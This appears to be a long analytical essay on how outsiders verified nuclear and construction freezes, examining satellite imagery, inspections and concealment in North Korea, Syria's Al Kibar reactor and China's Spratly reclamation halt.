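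Detection was a stronger safeguard against extra silos than against extra radars, because one extra silo was worth little and a useful cheat would have needed many. Suppose a hidden silo had an even chance of going unnoticed throughout its construction. If the chances were independent, ten silos would all escape detection less than once in a thousand attempts, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. The odds of escape would be higher if all ten stood in one neglected region, because a single gap in the search would hide them together. One radar was enough to matter, so a cheat had to hide only one, and the Americans missed the radar at Krasnoyarsk for years.

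## North Korea's frozen reactors and hidden enrichment plants

A single hidden plant could matter more in North Korea than the Krasnoyarsk radar had in the Soviet Union, because in the early 1990s North Korea was not yet known to have nuclear weapons. It had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985. In 1992 it reportedly told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks nuclear material, that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel. IAEA inspectors concluded that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989. North Korea restricted their inspections and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The crisis ended on 21 October 1994, when the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, whose first effect was a freeze.

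### Five sites under seal

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and North Korea's known programme was for plutonium. A reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* gave North Korea one month to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" and required it to dismantle them later. The IAEA listed five facilities. Three were in working order at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang: a reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, the plant that made its fuel rods, and the reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The other two were unfinished reactors, one of 50 megawatts at Yongbyon and one of 200 megawatts at Taechon.

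In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, a type it considered harder to misuse for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until then it would send fuel oil. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal, defended it to a congressional committee in early 1995, in testimony included in the Nautilus Institute's *North Korean Military and Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2015). He said that the two unfinished reactors would have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and that the fuel already unloaded from the small reactor held enough for four or five. The United States would check compliance through both IAEA inspections and its own national technical means.

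The inspectors had far better access than either side had under the 1972 agreements. *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how they first visited in late November 1994, confirmed that the three working plants had stopped, and kept a permanent presence in the country afterwards. At those plants they put tamper-indicating seals on equipment, ran video cameras and made visits at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. At the two unfinished reactors, where satellites could have done much of the work, they photographed the construction as a baseline and returned a few times a year to take new pictures for comparison.

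Satellites could not have replaced the inspectors inside the reprocessing plant, and even the inspectors could not monitor everything there. North Korea insisted on running the machines that separate plutonium for a short time each month to maintain them. The inspectors watched some of these runs but could not rule out others. North Korea also refused to let them put instruments on the tanks of liquid waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

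A third gap was that the IAEA could not rule out a store of reactor parts at a site North Korea had never shown it, though it was confident that building had stopped. The freeze also covered parts made for the unfinished reactors, including the graphite blocks that surround the fuel. North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only half the blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the larger one, although the US defence secretary had testified that the reactors were due for completion in 1995 and 1996 respectively.

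### What a working plant gives off

Inspectors were absent from North Korea from the end of 2002 to July 2007 and have been again since April 2009. During those periods, observers have had to judge from outside the country whether the plants were running.

Until North Korea blew up the small reactor's cooling tower in 2008, vapour above it showed when the reactor was running. Since then the main sign has been water that the plant discharges into the river. According to Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*, the IAEA saw no indication of operation from early December 2018 until July 2021, when the discharge resumed.

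Flowing water is weaker evidence than warm water, because operators also run the pumps during tests. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports both at a newer light-water reactor at Yongbyon. A strong outflow began in mid-October 2023. In mid-December, during a cold spell, satellite images showed melting ice and steam where the water entered the river. The IAEA concluded from the warmth that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. This method depended on cold weather and did not measure the reactor's power, which affects how much plutonium it produces. At the small reactor, frequent images helped the IAEA count eleven shutdowns of a few days each and one of up to 26 days in the year to August 2024, a pattern that matched earlier operating cycles.

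At the reprocessing plant, analysts watch the steam plant that supplies its heat. Steam is a more ambiguous sign than warm river water because the reprocessing plant also uses it for other work. In 2021 the steam plant ran for about five months, which the IAEA judged long enough to reprocess a full load of fuel. In the summer of 2023 it ran on and off for about two months, which the IAEA judged consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. The steam plant burns coal, so a growing coal heap may hint at upcoming reprocessing, but this is the weakest of these signs because the coal can also be used for heating.

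Even earlier, windows in the outer walls of the reprocessing plant had confused analysts, as David Albright, a physicist who follows nuclear programmes, recalled in *Presentations by David Albright*. Some thought the plant was so obvious that it must be a decoy and that the real one was somewhere else.

Thermal cameras could in principle detect warm water or a warm roof in any season. In 2023 the British company Satellite Vu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take high-resolution thermal images. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the announcement of a seminar at Stanford's AI institute, describes an experiment in which imagery analysts and students compared thermal images with ordinary ones and other open sources, and confirmed that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". This is modest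 support for the method, because by the time of the seminar, in April 2024, the IAEA had already reported both the small reactor's restart and the light-water reactor's warm discharge, so the thermal images may have corroborated a known fact. The researchers also acknowledged that no automatic method could tell whether a site was making weapons material, because the visible signs are subtle, differ between plants and may be deliberately hidden.

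### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

By the autumn of 1998, satellite images and other intelligence had led American officials to suspect a secret nuclear site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Geumchang-ri), in north-west North Korea. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the images showed enormous heaps of excavated soil, and some analysts thought the cavern must be big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. There were also dams and a pipeline that could have belonged to a reactor's cooling system. A reactor or reprocessing plant there would have broken the freeze North Korea had agreed to a few years earlier.

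Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, doubted in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that satellite pictures could show what an underground site was for, and argued for a visit. The Agreed Framework gave the United States no right to visit on demand, so American officials had to negotiate access. In November 1998 an American delegation left Pyongyang without acceptable terms after 12 hours of talks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea said the suspected site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to open it.

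North Korea dropped the demand for cash in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States instead offered a pilot project to help grow potatoes and continued to send large amounts of food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI estimates that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the visit, worth about $300 million. This matches the amount of cash it had originally demanded, so the food may have been payment for the visit.

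Fourteen Americans, including technical specialists, examined the site from 20 to 22 May 1999 and found an extensive, empty tunnel complex. The State Department published its conclusions on 25 June, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Digging was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. The Federation of American Scientists reports the technical finding that the site's size and layout made it unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing, although major alterations could change that.

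Reporters asked how the government could be certain, since North Korea had had months to clear the site. The spokesman, James Rubin, replied that nobody could have pulled the wool over the team's eyes "when there wasn't any wool", the Acronym Institute reported. The shape of the tunnels was stronger evidence, because a builder can remove machinery in half a year but cannot easily make a cavern smaller. The visit could not establish what North Korea had intended the tunnels for, and the United States had secured a right to return for that reason. A second team went in May 2000 and found the site unfinished, empty and unchanged, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

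The satellites had correctly detected the digging, but it was a mistake to infer its purpose from the volume of soil, because a large cavern could have many military or civilian uses. Only people inside the site could determine what it was for, and it took them more than half a year to get in.

### The centrifuge hall that visitors were shown

A country can also produce material for a bomb by enriching uranium, which needs no reactor. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge raises that share slightly by spinning uranium gas, and engineers link many centrifuges in a cascade to raise it further. The plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building, uses modest power and has no plume or river outflow like a reactor's. Iran's enrichment sites have been hard to judge from above for the same reasons.

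In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA asked North Korea to confirm or deny this, but the reply did not address the question. The dispute led North Korea to announce on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the sequence of events. From 21 to 24 December, North Korean staff cut seals and disabled cameras at the small reactor, at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and at the fuel and reprocessing plants. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on the 31st. The inspectors had reported each step as it happened, but other governments did not use the warning to stop the restart.

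Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new agreement to shut the plants, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Two months later it publicly admitted to an enrichment programme, and in September it said the experimental phase was over, a claim few outsiders accepted.

On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed its uranium enrichment programme to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) describes a modern hall with 2,000 centrifuges at the fuel fabrication site. He had expected a couple of dozen, and called the sight of "hundreds and hundreds" stunning, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). In the slides for his *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), a North Korean official reminds him that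 nobody had believed the 2009 announcement of the programme, "including you, Dr. Hecker".

The building was visible in images before Hecker's visit. It belonged to the fuel plant, one of the five sites covered by the 1994 freeze, and Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) includes a photograph by an earlier visitor, Keith Luse, of a machine shop there with its lathes removed. Hecker's slides include a satellite image of Yongbyon taken eight days before his visit. Commercial satellites also recorded the new blue roof that the building got during the conversion, but a new roof on an old factory is weak evidence of what is inside. By contrast, the light-water reactor he saw on the same trip was at an early stage of construction in the open. His hosts expected it to run in 2012, but it started up in 2023, so outsiders could see the construction about 13 years before the reactor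 ran.

IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea had at most 19 months to install the hall's equipment. That is quick for a first attempt at a complicated plant, which suggests that North Korea had already assembled and run centrifuges somewhere else.

### Kangson and the plants since

A likely candidate for that earlier plant is a large building at Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, which researchers from the Middlebury Institute publicly identified in 2018 as a suspected enrichment site. *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) reproduces an image of it under construction in 2002. For at least part of that year, IAEA inspectors were living at Yongbyon and the freeze was still in force. Although the image existed, nobody outside government made the connection for 16 years. Searching for such a building is laborious. Stanford HAI estimates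 that one analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of imagery, so reviewing the 3.5 million square kilometres that one commercial fleet can photograph in a day would take 35,000 people.

Analysts took only months to recognise the next plant, at Yongbyon, because they were already watching the site and could compare the building with Kangson. Construction began in mid-December 2024, according to Beyond Parallel (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Lewis and Lair measured a central hall about 95 m long and 24 m wide, which would cover some 23 pixels at 10 m resolution and about 250 at 3 m. The hall had a roof by 10 April 2025. On 9 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board that the building resembled the Kangson plant. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises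 in North Korea, found that a series of commercial images appeared to support him. Beyond Parallel agreed that the buildings were similar but wanted more information before confirming the new one's use.

Beyond Parallel (2026) identified generators, fuel tanks and cooling units beside the building, which fit an enrichment plant but also many other factories. On 3 June 2026 the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a hall full of centrifuges, and North Korean media published photographs without saying where the hall was. VERTIC, a London organisation that researches treaty verification, placed the hall in the new building. The IAEA did the same in a report of 28 August, which The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* summarises. The agency matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction, when the layout was still exposed.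 The building has centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades.

Images gave the first warning about half a year after work began, and North Korea itself supplied proof of the purpose a year later, as it had in 2010. It wants other countries to know that it can make bombs, which gives it a reason to reveal such work. A state with a secret programme would not have that reason.

According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), VERTIC estimates that North Korea's plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That would be enough for 15 bombs at 25 kg each, a common planning figure. The estimate depends on how many centrifuges are installed and how well they work, which satellite images don't show.

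The Straits Times reports that an annex North Korea built at Kangson in early 2024 appears to have started operating in January 2026. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that work on an extension to the original Yongbyon hall began in mid-September 2026 and that the exterior was complete by late October. *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) notes that the news service NK Pro had reported the work in September, two months before Grossi confirmed it. Outsiders with commercial images can now spot a six-week construction project at a known site while it is under way.

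The number of enrichment plants remains uncertain. Besides Yongbyon and Kangson, The Korea Times names Kusong, in the north-west, as a place where North Korea is thought to enrich uranium. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day.

The plutonium plants are also active. Grossi said in April 2026 that activity was rising at the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the light-water reactor (Euronews, 2026). In its August report, the IAEA said it had found signs that North Korea had finished a round of reprocessing (Financial News, 2026).

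### A list of sites or a whole programme

The Agreed Framework worked well at the five listed sites. The small reactor and the reprocessing plant stood idle for eight years. North Korea never resumed building the two large reactors, even after the freeze ended, and by June 2025, according to 38 North, it was dismantling the 50-megawatt one. The two could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but they never made any. The effect of a construction freeze can last after the agreement ends, because an unfinished plant may not be worth completing after years of neglect.

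The freeze did not cover enrichment, because its list named only one kind of plant. North Korea had made wider promises, however. The Agreed Framework obliged it to take steps to implement a denuclearisation declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare any it had. Bush administration officials called the secret programme a violation of the Agreed Framework, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that this was the general view. Inspectors could check the listed plants but had very little means of checking the wider promises. The Agreed Framework had postponed the IAEA's broader investigation until work on the light-water reactors was well advanced, and that work fell behind.

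Negotiators repeated the pattern in February 2012, when North Korea announced a moratorium on uranium enrichment at Yongbyon and agreed to let the IAEA monitor it. The terms, quoted in IAEA (2012), named no other site. The arrangement collapsed within weeks, after North Korea announced a rocket launch. If it had lasted, inspectors could have certified full compliance at Yongbyon while centrifuges ran at Kangson.

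John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues that any new process should start with a freeze on all production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. This would close the gap on paper, but observers could no longer just watch a few known coordinates, as they can when a freeze covers only listed sites. They would need a complete declaration from North Korea and a way to test it, which means searching the rest of the country for buildings that look like warehouses. The search would produce more cases like Kumchang-ri, so the agreement would need to give inspectors a right to enter suspicious sites at short notice. Without that right, each false alarm could take months of bargaining to clear up, and North Korea could use the same months to finish installing centrifuges at a real plant.

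## Syria's concealed reactor at Al Kibar

Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar is probably the hardest case on record for remote observation, because outsiders had to recognise a single disguised building. Syria had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare any reactor it was building, though it had not promised to stop building anything. Work began in 2001 in a canyon near the Euphrates, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israeli jets destroyed the nearly finished building on 6 September 2007, and Syria denied that it had been a reactor.

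President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in late 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*. Observers' earlier judgements can therefore be checked against the IAEA's finding.

### What a reactor should look like

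The reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, the type North Korea runs at Yongbyon. *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) estimated its thermal power at 20 to 25 megawatts, enough to make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

Such a plant should be far easier to recognise from above than a hall of centrifuges. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008), Yongbyon had a tall, thin stack that vented carbon dioxide from the reactor's primary cooling circuit and a shorter, thicker tower that cooled the water in the secondary circuit. The Syrian building had neither. Much of its reactor was below ground, and a false façade made the building resemble the Byzantine fortresses along that stretch of the river, according to Pabian's *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015), a study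 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| Feature | Usual sign of a plutonium reactor | What showed at Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | A tall central hall above lower wings | A plain box, after builders added thin outer walls and a light roof |
| Cooling | A cooling tower or large water works | No tower; pipes to an underground tank |
| Ventilation | A tall stack | No obvious stack |
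| Electricity | Heavy supply equipment | No visible power lines |
| Security | Conspicuous guarding | Very little |

Cooling was the hardest of these signs to hide. American intelligence officials described the cooling system to reporters in April (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to the underground tank. Pumps would have pushed the water through heat exchangers, and a separate pipeline would have returned it hot to the river. The warm discharge would probably have revealed the reactor once it was running, as it later did at Yongbyon, but construction would have been over by then. Syria finished the pipeline and the pump house only in early August 2007, about a month before the raid.

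The American officials took the lack of power lines as evidence that Syria did not intend the reactor to generate electricity. But *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a news report, quotes a later study by Albright and Brannan that lists power lines among the features Syrian engineers went to "astonishing lengths" to hide. If the lines were hidden, their absence from the images shows little about the reactor's purpose. The lack of switching equipment was better evidence, because that equipment is bulkier and so harder to hide.

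### Photographs from inside

American suspicions began with information, acquired from 2001 onwards, that pointed to contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials going back to about 1997. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in Deir ez-Zor, searched images of the region, and found a large unidentified building near the river. The only high-quality images in the archive showed the building already complete on the outside. The analysts had found the right building and suspected the right countries, but they still could not tell what the building was for.

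They could tell in the spring of 2007, when they acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, at different stages of construction. The photographs showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the openings for control rods and fuel, arranged in a pattern like Yongbyon's. Some showed the building before the outer walls and false roof were added, when its profile also resembled Yongbyon's.

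The officials would not say who had obtained the photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) relays the journalist David Makovsky's account that Israeli agents copied them in early March 2007 from a computer in Vienna belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was attending an IAEA meeting. In another account, agents copied files from a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July, too late to explain the American conclusion.

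Photographs from an unnamed source could have been forged or taken somewhere else, so the analysts checked them against satellite images. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls between the two sets of pictures. They also followed a ventilation duct in the photographs across a room and out through a window, then found it in the same place in the satellite images. Once they knew what the building was, they could explain other features of the site. The pipes in the canyon were a cooling supply, and the site had none of the fuel storage an oil-fired power station would need and no pipes leading away to irrigate fields.

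Knowing the location also made old, coarse images useful. Pabian writes that the only public evidence for the start of construction, in about late July 2001, came from archived images with resolutions between 80 and 250 m. Albright and Brannan measured the building at about 47 m on each side, which is only a third of the area of one 80 m pixel, so the change in the images was presumably the disturbed ground around it. The method relies on what Pabian calls a negation date, the date of the last image in which a facility is still absent. It works only if the coordinates are already known, since nobody would investigate every altered pixel in a desert.

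Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, acknowledged in remarks reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2008) that a report from a foreign partner first identified the structure as a reactor. He said the agency would soon have reached the same conclusion without it. That is possible, but the officers he praised began their intensive work in April 2007, when, according to Makovsky, the photographs had already been stolen, and earlier images had not shown conclusively that the structure was a reactor. The pump house might have provided the decisive evidence in August, when the reactor was almost ready.

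Outside researchers Albright and Brannan found the site within seven weeks of the bombing, helped by newspaper reports that the target resembled a North Korean reactor. They obtained a commercial image of a large part of eastern Syria, taken on 10 August 2007, and after a long search found a square building 780 m from the river with a pump station on the bank. An older image on Google Earth showed the building without the pump station, and they thought its absence would have made the site's purpose very difficult to interpret.

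They misread the roof, taking a faint square on it as a sign that Syria might still add an upper storey like Yongbyon's, and they considered the building too unfinished for a definite comparison. According to the American account, the exterior was complete and the builders had covered the tall hall. Sharper images would have helped little, because even at 30 cm resolution, where the building fills about 24,500 pixels, every pixel shows its outer shell.

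Construction lasted about six years, and foreign governments knew the building's purpose for roughly the last five or six months. American officials considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, later said Israel believed it had about two months before the reactor began operating, according to Al Majalla. Under the standard of detection "in time to respond", the warning left enough time for an air strike but little for inspections or bargaining.

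### The clean-up

Syria began clearing the site within days of the raid. The American briefing describes crews working at night, covering the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins and opening holes in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October 2007 they blew up what remained, and by the end of the month they had buried it. They then put up a light metal building over it and started a pipeline from the site's pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away, which would have given the pumps the innocent purpose they had lacked.

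The officials considered this behaviour inconsistent with peaceful intentions. It was suspicious, since a government that had lost an ordinary building would have had good reason to show reporters the ruins. But a state might also hurry to clear a bombed missile store, so the haste was better evidence that Syria was hiding something than of what it was hiding. The roofs that Iran later put over bombed nuclear buildings pose a similar problem.

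Syria's demolition, which was meant to remove evidence, also produced more specific evidence by briefly exposing the building's interior to satellites. It stripped away the light walls and left the parts made of heavily reinforced concrete, including the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel. Their positions matched those implied by the photographs that the Americans had held since the spring.

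The United States withheld its findings from the public for seven months, which officials said was to avoid pushing Syria into retaliation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) records that its director general informed the board of the allegation on 2 June 2008. The ruins had been buried since the previous October. Syria let inspectors visit that month but afterwards would not discuss in any substance what the building had been. The inspectors' samples contained uranium particles, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. The IAEA concluded that the particles' chemical composition did not fit that explanation, and Othman publicly rejected its conclusion in 2009.

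In May 2011 the IAEA found it "very likely" that the building was a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board found Syria in non-compliance the following month, according to Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. The IAEA's finding was correct, but confirming it took 15 years and depended partly on the cooling system, which the builders had put underground. On 29 August 2026 inspectors returned to watch the excavation and saw that the system was consistent with a reactor's, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

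The rest of the programme stayed hidden for longer. At the 2008 briefing, reporters asked where the fuel would have come from and where Syria would have extracted the plutonium, and the officials identified no plant for either. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme. Ynetnews reported that Albright's institute later named a suspected uranium conversion plant at Marj as-Sultan and thought Syria had tried to disguise it after the raid. The IAEA told its board in a 2012 report that it could not assess the nature of three related locations.

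In July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about another site. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The IAEA also linked one of the three related locations to making fuel and another to planned reprocessing. Israel had been closely watching a storage site for two years, Axios reported in *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026), but the inspectors needed Syria's invitation to see what was inside. Grossi said the former government's intentions still "cannot be judged".

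### A hotel in Shiraz

Pabian contrasts Al Kibar with a hotel near the Iranian city of Shiraz that looked like a reactor early in its construction. Google Earth images showed a large, deep, circular excavation, and the concrete foundation in it resembled the early stages of a reactor at Arak. Iran had also told the IAEA that it would build a research reactor at Shiraz, so suspicion would have been reasonable. Photographs posted online and construction websites were enough to identify the building as a 30-storey cylindrical hotel beside a shopping mall, and an older satellite image showed that the land had been an amusement park in 2005.

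There was also a false alarm over a suspected centrifuge plant in north-east Syria. A journalist interviewed the chief engineer who built it, and researchers compared photographs and made a three-dimensional model. The evidence indicated that the plant was a cotton-spinning mill.

How strongly a picture suggests a reactor depends on what is already known about the site. Suppose, as an invented example, that a round foundation of this kind is 50 times as common at reactor sites as at other large building sites. If one large site in 5,000 is a secret reactor, finding such a foundation raises the chance that the site is a reactor to about 1 per cent. If reliable information has already raised the chance at that location to one in ten, the same foundation raises it to about 85 per cent. The plain box at Al Kibar barely raised the chance, because many innocent buildings look like that.

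Human sources can also give false information, which satellite images can help test. Pabian recounts an Iranian dissident group's claim that a secret enrichment plant lay under north-eastern Tehran. The researcher Jeffrey Lewis found a European technician's GPS track of a visit to the site, contacted the technician, and concluded that the site was most likely a centre for processing identity badges. A blogger showed that the group's supposed photograph of the underground interior was cropped from a company brochure picture taken above ground. Satellite images showed that construction had begun too early to fit the group's account of why the site existed.

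A claim about a site can remain unresolved even when its location is known. In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Qusayr, another Syrian site, might hold an underground reactor, an enrichment plant or fuel from Al Kibar. In *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues examined commercial images and found some features consistent with the report, but could not confirm any of its claims or establish the site's purpose. Without the photographs from inside Al Kibar, its purpose might also have remained uncertain until its cooling water began to warm the Euphrates.

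## Two halts announced by China: island building and coal plants

Artificial islands and coal-fired power stations are far easier to recognise than the building at Al Kibar, which analysts struggled to identify, and China built both in plain view. In 2015 it announced that it had stopped creating land in the South China Sea, and in 2016 and 2017 its central government ordered provinces and companies to cancel, stop or delay many coal plants. No agreement gave foreigners a right to inspect either kind of site, so outsiders tested the announcements with commercial images. They could usually see whether work was going on, but it was harder to establish what the announcements had covered and, for the coal plants, whether the government could make its own builders stop.

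### The Spratly Islands in 2015

The Spratlys are a group of reefs and islets that China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim in whole or in part. China occupies seven of the reefs. In December 2013 it began dredging sand onto them to make dry land, a process called land reclamation. By June 2015 it had added more than 2,900 acres (11.7 square kilometres), according to a Pentagon estimate in Lincoln Daily News' *China's land reclamation in South China Sea grows* (2015).

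On 16 June 2015 Lu Kang, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that reclamation on "some stationed islands and reefs" in the Spratly (Nansha) Islands would be complete "in the upcoming days". *Diplomacy Changes, Construction Continues* (2015) quotes the statement. It was published by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that publishes satellite images of the disputed reefs. *Nansha reclamation to end soon* (Li, 2015), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that China would then build facilities on the new land "to meet relevant functional requirements". The ministry later said that the work had finished at the end of June. On 5 August the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters in Kuala Lumpur that "China has already stopped" and invited them to take a plane and look.

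When Lu made his announcement, AMTI judged that reclamation was complete at two of the seven reefs, nearly complete at three and under way at Mischief and Subi Reefs. It measured 5.42 square kilometres of new land at Mischief and 3.95 at Subi. The new land at Mischief alone would have covered about 54,000 pixels in a free satellite image with 10 m resolution, so anyone could have followed its growth.

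Later images partly supported China's claim. Rappler (2015) reported that Victor Robert Lee, an independent analyst, counted 14 dredgers at Subi on 5 June but only two on 18 July, and concluded that dredging there had "essentially been stopped". One of the two was connected to a sediment pipe, but Lee could not tell whether it was working. The Japan Times (2015) reported that in August David Shear, an American assistant defence secretary, said it was not clear to the Pentagon that China had stopped, though it might only be "finishing up".

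Images from early September were less ambiguous. *Potential New Runway Presents New Headaches* (Poling, 2015) includes pictures of Subi, taken on 3 September, that show one dredger completing reclamation on the north-eastern rim and another widening the channel into the lagoon. On 8 September a dredger was widening a channel at Mischief. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the same think tank, noted in an accompanying essay that the dredging came more than a month after Wang's statement. Lincoln Daily News reported that Wang, speaking in Beijing that month, did not address whether reclamation had ended.

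The Pentagon later concluded that the major reclamation ended in October 2015, by which time China had added more than 3,200 acres, according to International Business Times (2016). MarineLink reported that James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, also told the Senate that work had continued after 5 August. On this evidence, the ministry announced completion about three months early and Wang announced it about two months early. The amount of land involved was fairly small, since the two Pentagon totals differ by about 300 acres, a little under a tenth of the whole, and China may have added some of that in the last weeks of June.

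### What the statements did not cover

Wang's claim was false about Subi's rim, where a dredger was still making land. The dredgers in the channels are weaker evidence against it, because deepening a channel is not reclamation, even though crews can use the sand as fill. Wang also asked "who is building?" while crews were finishing a runway about 3,000 m long on Fiery Cross Reef, which would make his remarks false if taken literally. But his subject was reclamation, and as Glaser noted, he did not pledge to refrain from construction on the new islands. Lu had said outright that construction would follow and that some of it would serve military defence.

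That construction mattered more than the leftover dredging, and it did not break China's pledge on reclamation. AMTI's *Airstrips Near Completion* (2016) found that crews had begun levelling ground for the runways by February 2015 at Fiery Cross, in June or July at Subi, and in September or October at Mischief. The Mischief runway was nearly complete by January 2016, while the one at Fiery Cross had taken at least seven months. The Japan Times (2017), citing a Pentagon assessment, reported that by late 2016 China was building fixed weapons positions and 24 fighter-sized hangars on each of the three reefs, enough hangars in all for three regiments of fighters.

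The statements also contained no promise about the future. Lu announced that a project was finishing and did not rule out another. The Pentagon's annual report, as published by the USC US-China Institute, said China had "paused" reclamation. The Diplomat's *What US Intelligence Thinks About China's Militarization of the South China Sea* (2016) describes a February 2016 letter in which Clapper said he had no evidence of plans for significant further reclamation in the Spratlys. He added that the three largest reefs had room for more than 1,000 additional acres.

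It was also unclear where the halt applied. Lu's statement concerned some reefs in the Spratlys and did not mention the Paracels, another disputed group farther north. The Pentagon's figure of 3,200 acres also excluded the Paracels, according to PBS's *China has reclaimed 3,200 acres in South China Sea, Pentagon says*. In August 2017 Wang and the Philippine foreign secretary, Alan Peter Cayetano, said that China had stopped reclaiming land in 2015. Within days AMTI published images, some four days old, of reclamation continuing in the Paracels, according to Rappler (2017). The claim was wrong for the South China Sea as a whole but defensible if it meant only the Spratlys.

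When Lu made his statement, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that it changed China's message rather than its policy. The timing supports them, since five of the seven projects were finished or nearly so, and talks between Washington and Beijing were due to open six days later. China therefore gave up little by announcing the halt, and the fact that it mostly kept its word is weak evidence of whether it would have stopped work it still wanted to do.

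Outsiders could have tested a more precise statement with the images they already had. Such a statement would have listed the reefs, recorded each one's shoreline on a stated date, and specified how long the halt applied and whether it covered channel dredging, runways and hangars. Without such terms, or any body to apply them, the September images had no formal use in judging the halt. The Philippines did, however, file news reports about the images as evidence in its arbitration case against China.

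### New land at Antelope Reef

China resumed large-scale island building in October 2025 at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. It was the country's first significant work of this kind since 2017, according to AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* (2026). By March 2026 AMTI had measured about 1,490 acres of new land there, nearly as much as the 1,504 acres at Mischief Reef, China's largest outpost in the South China Sea.

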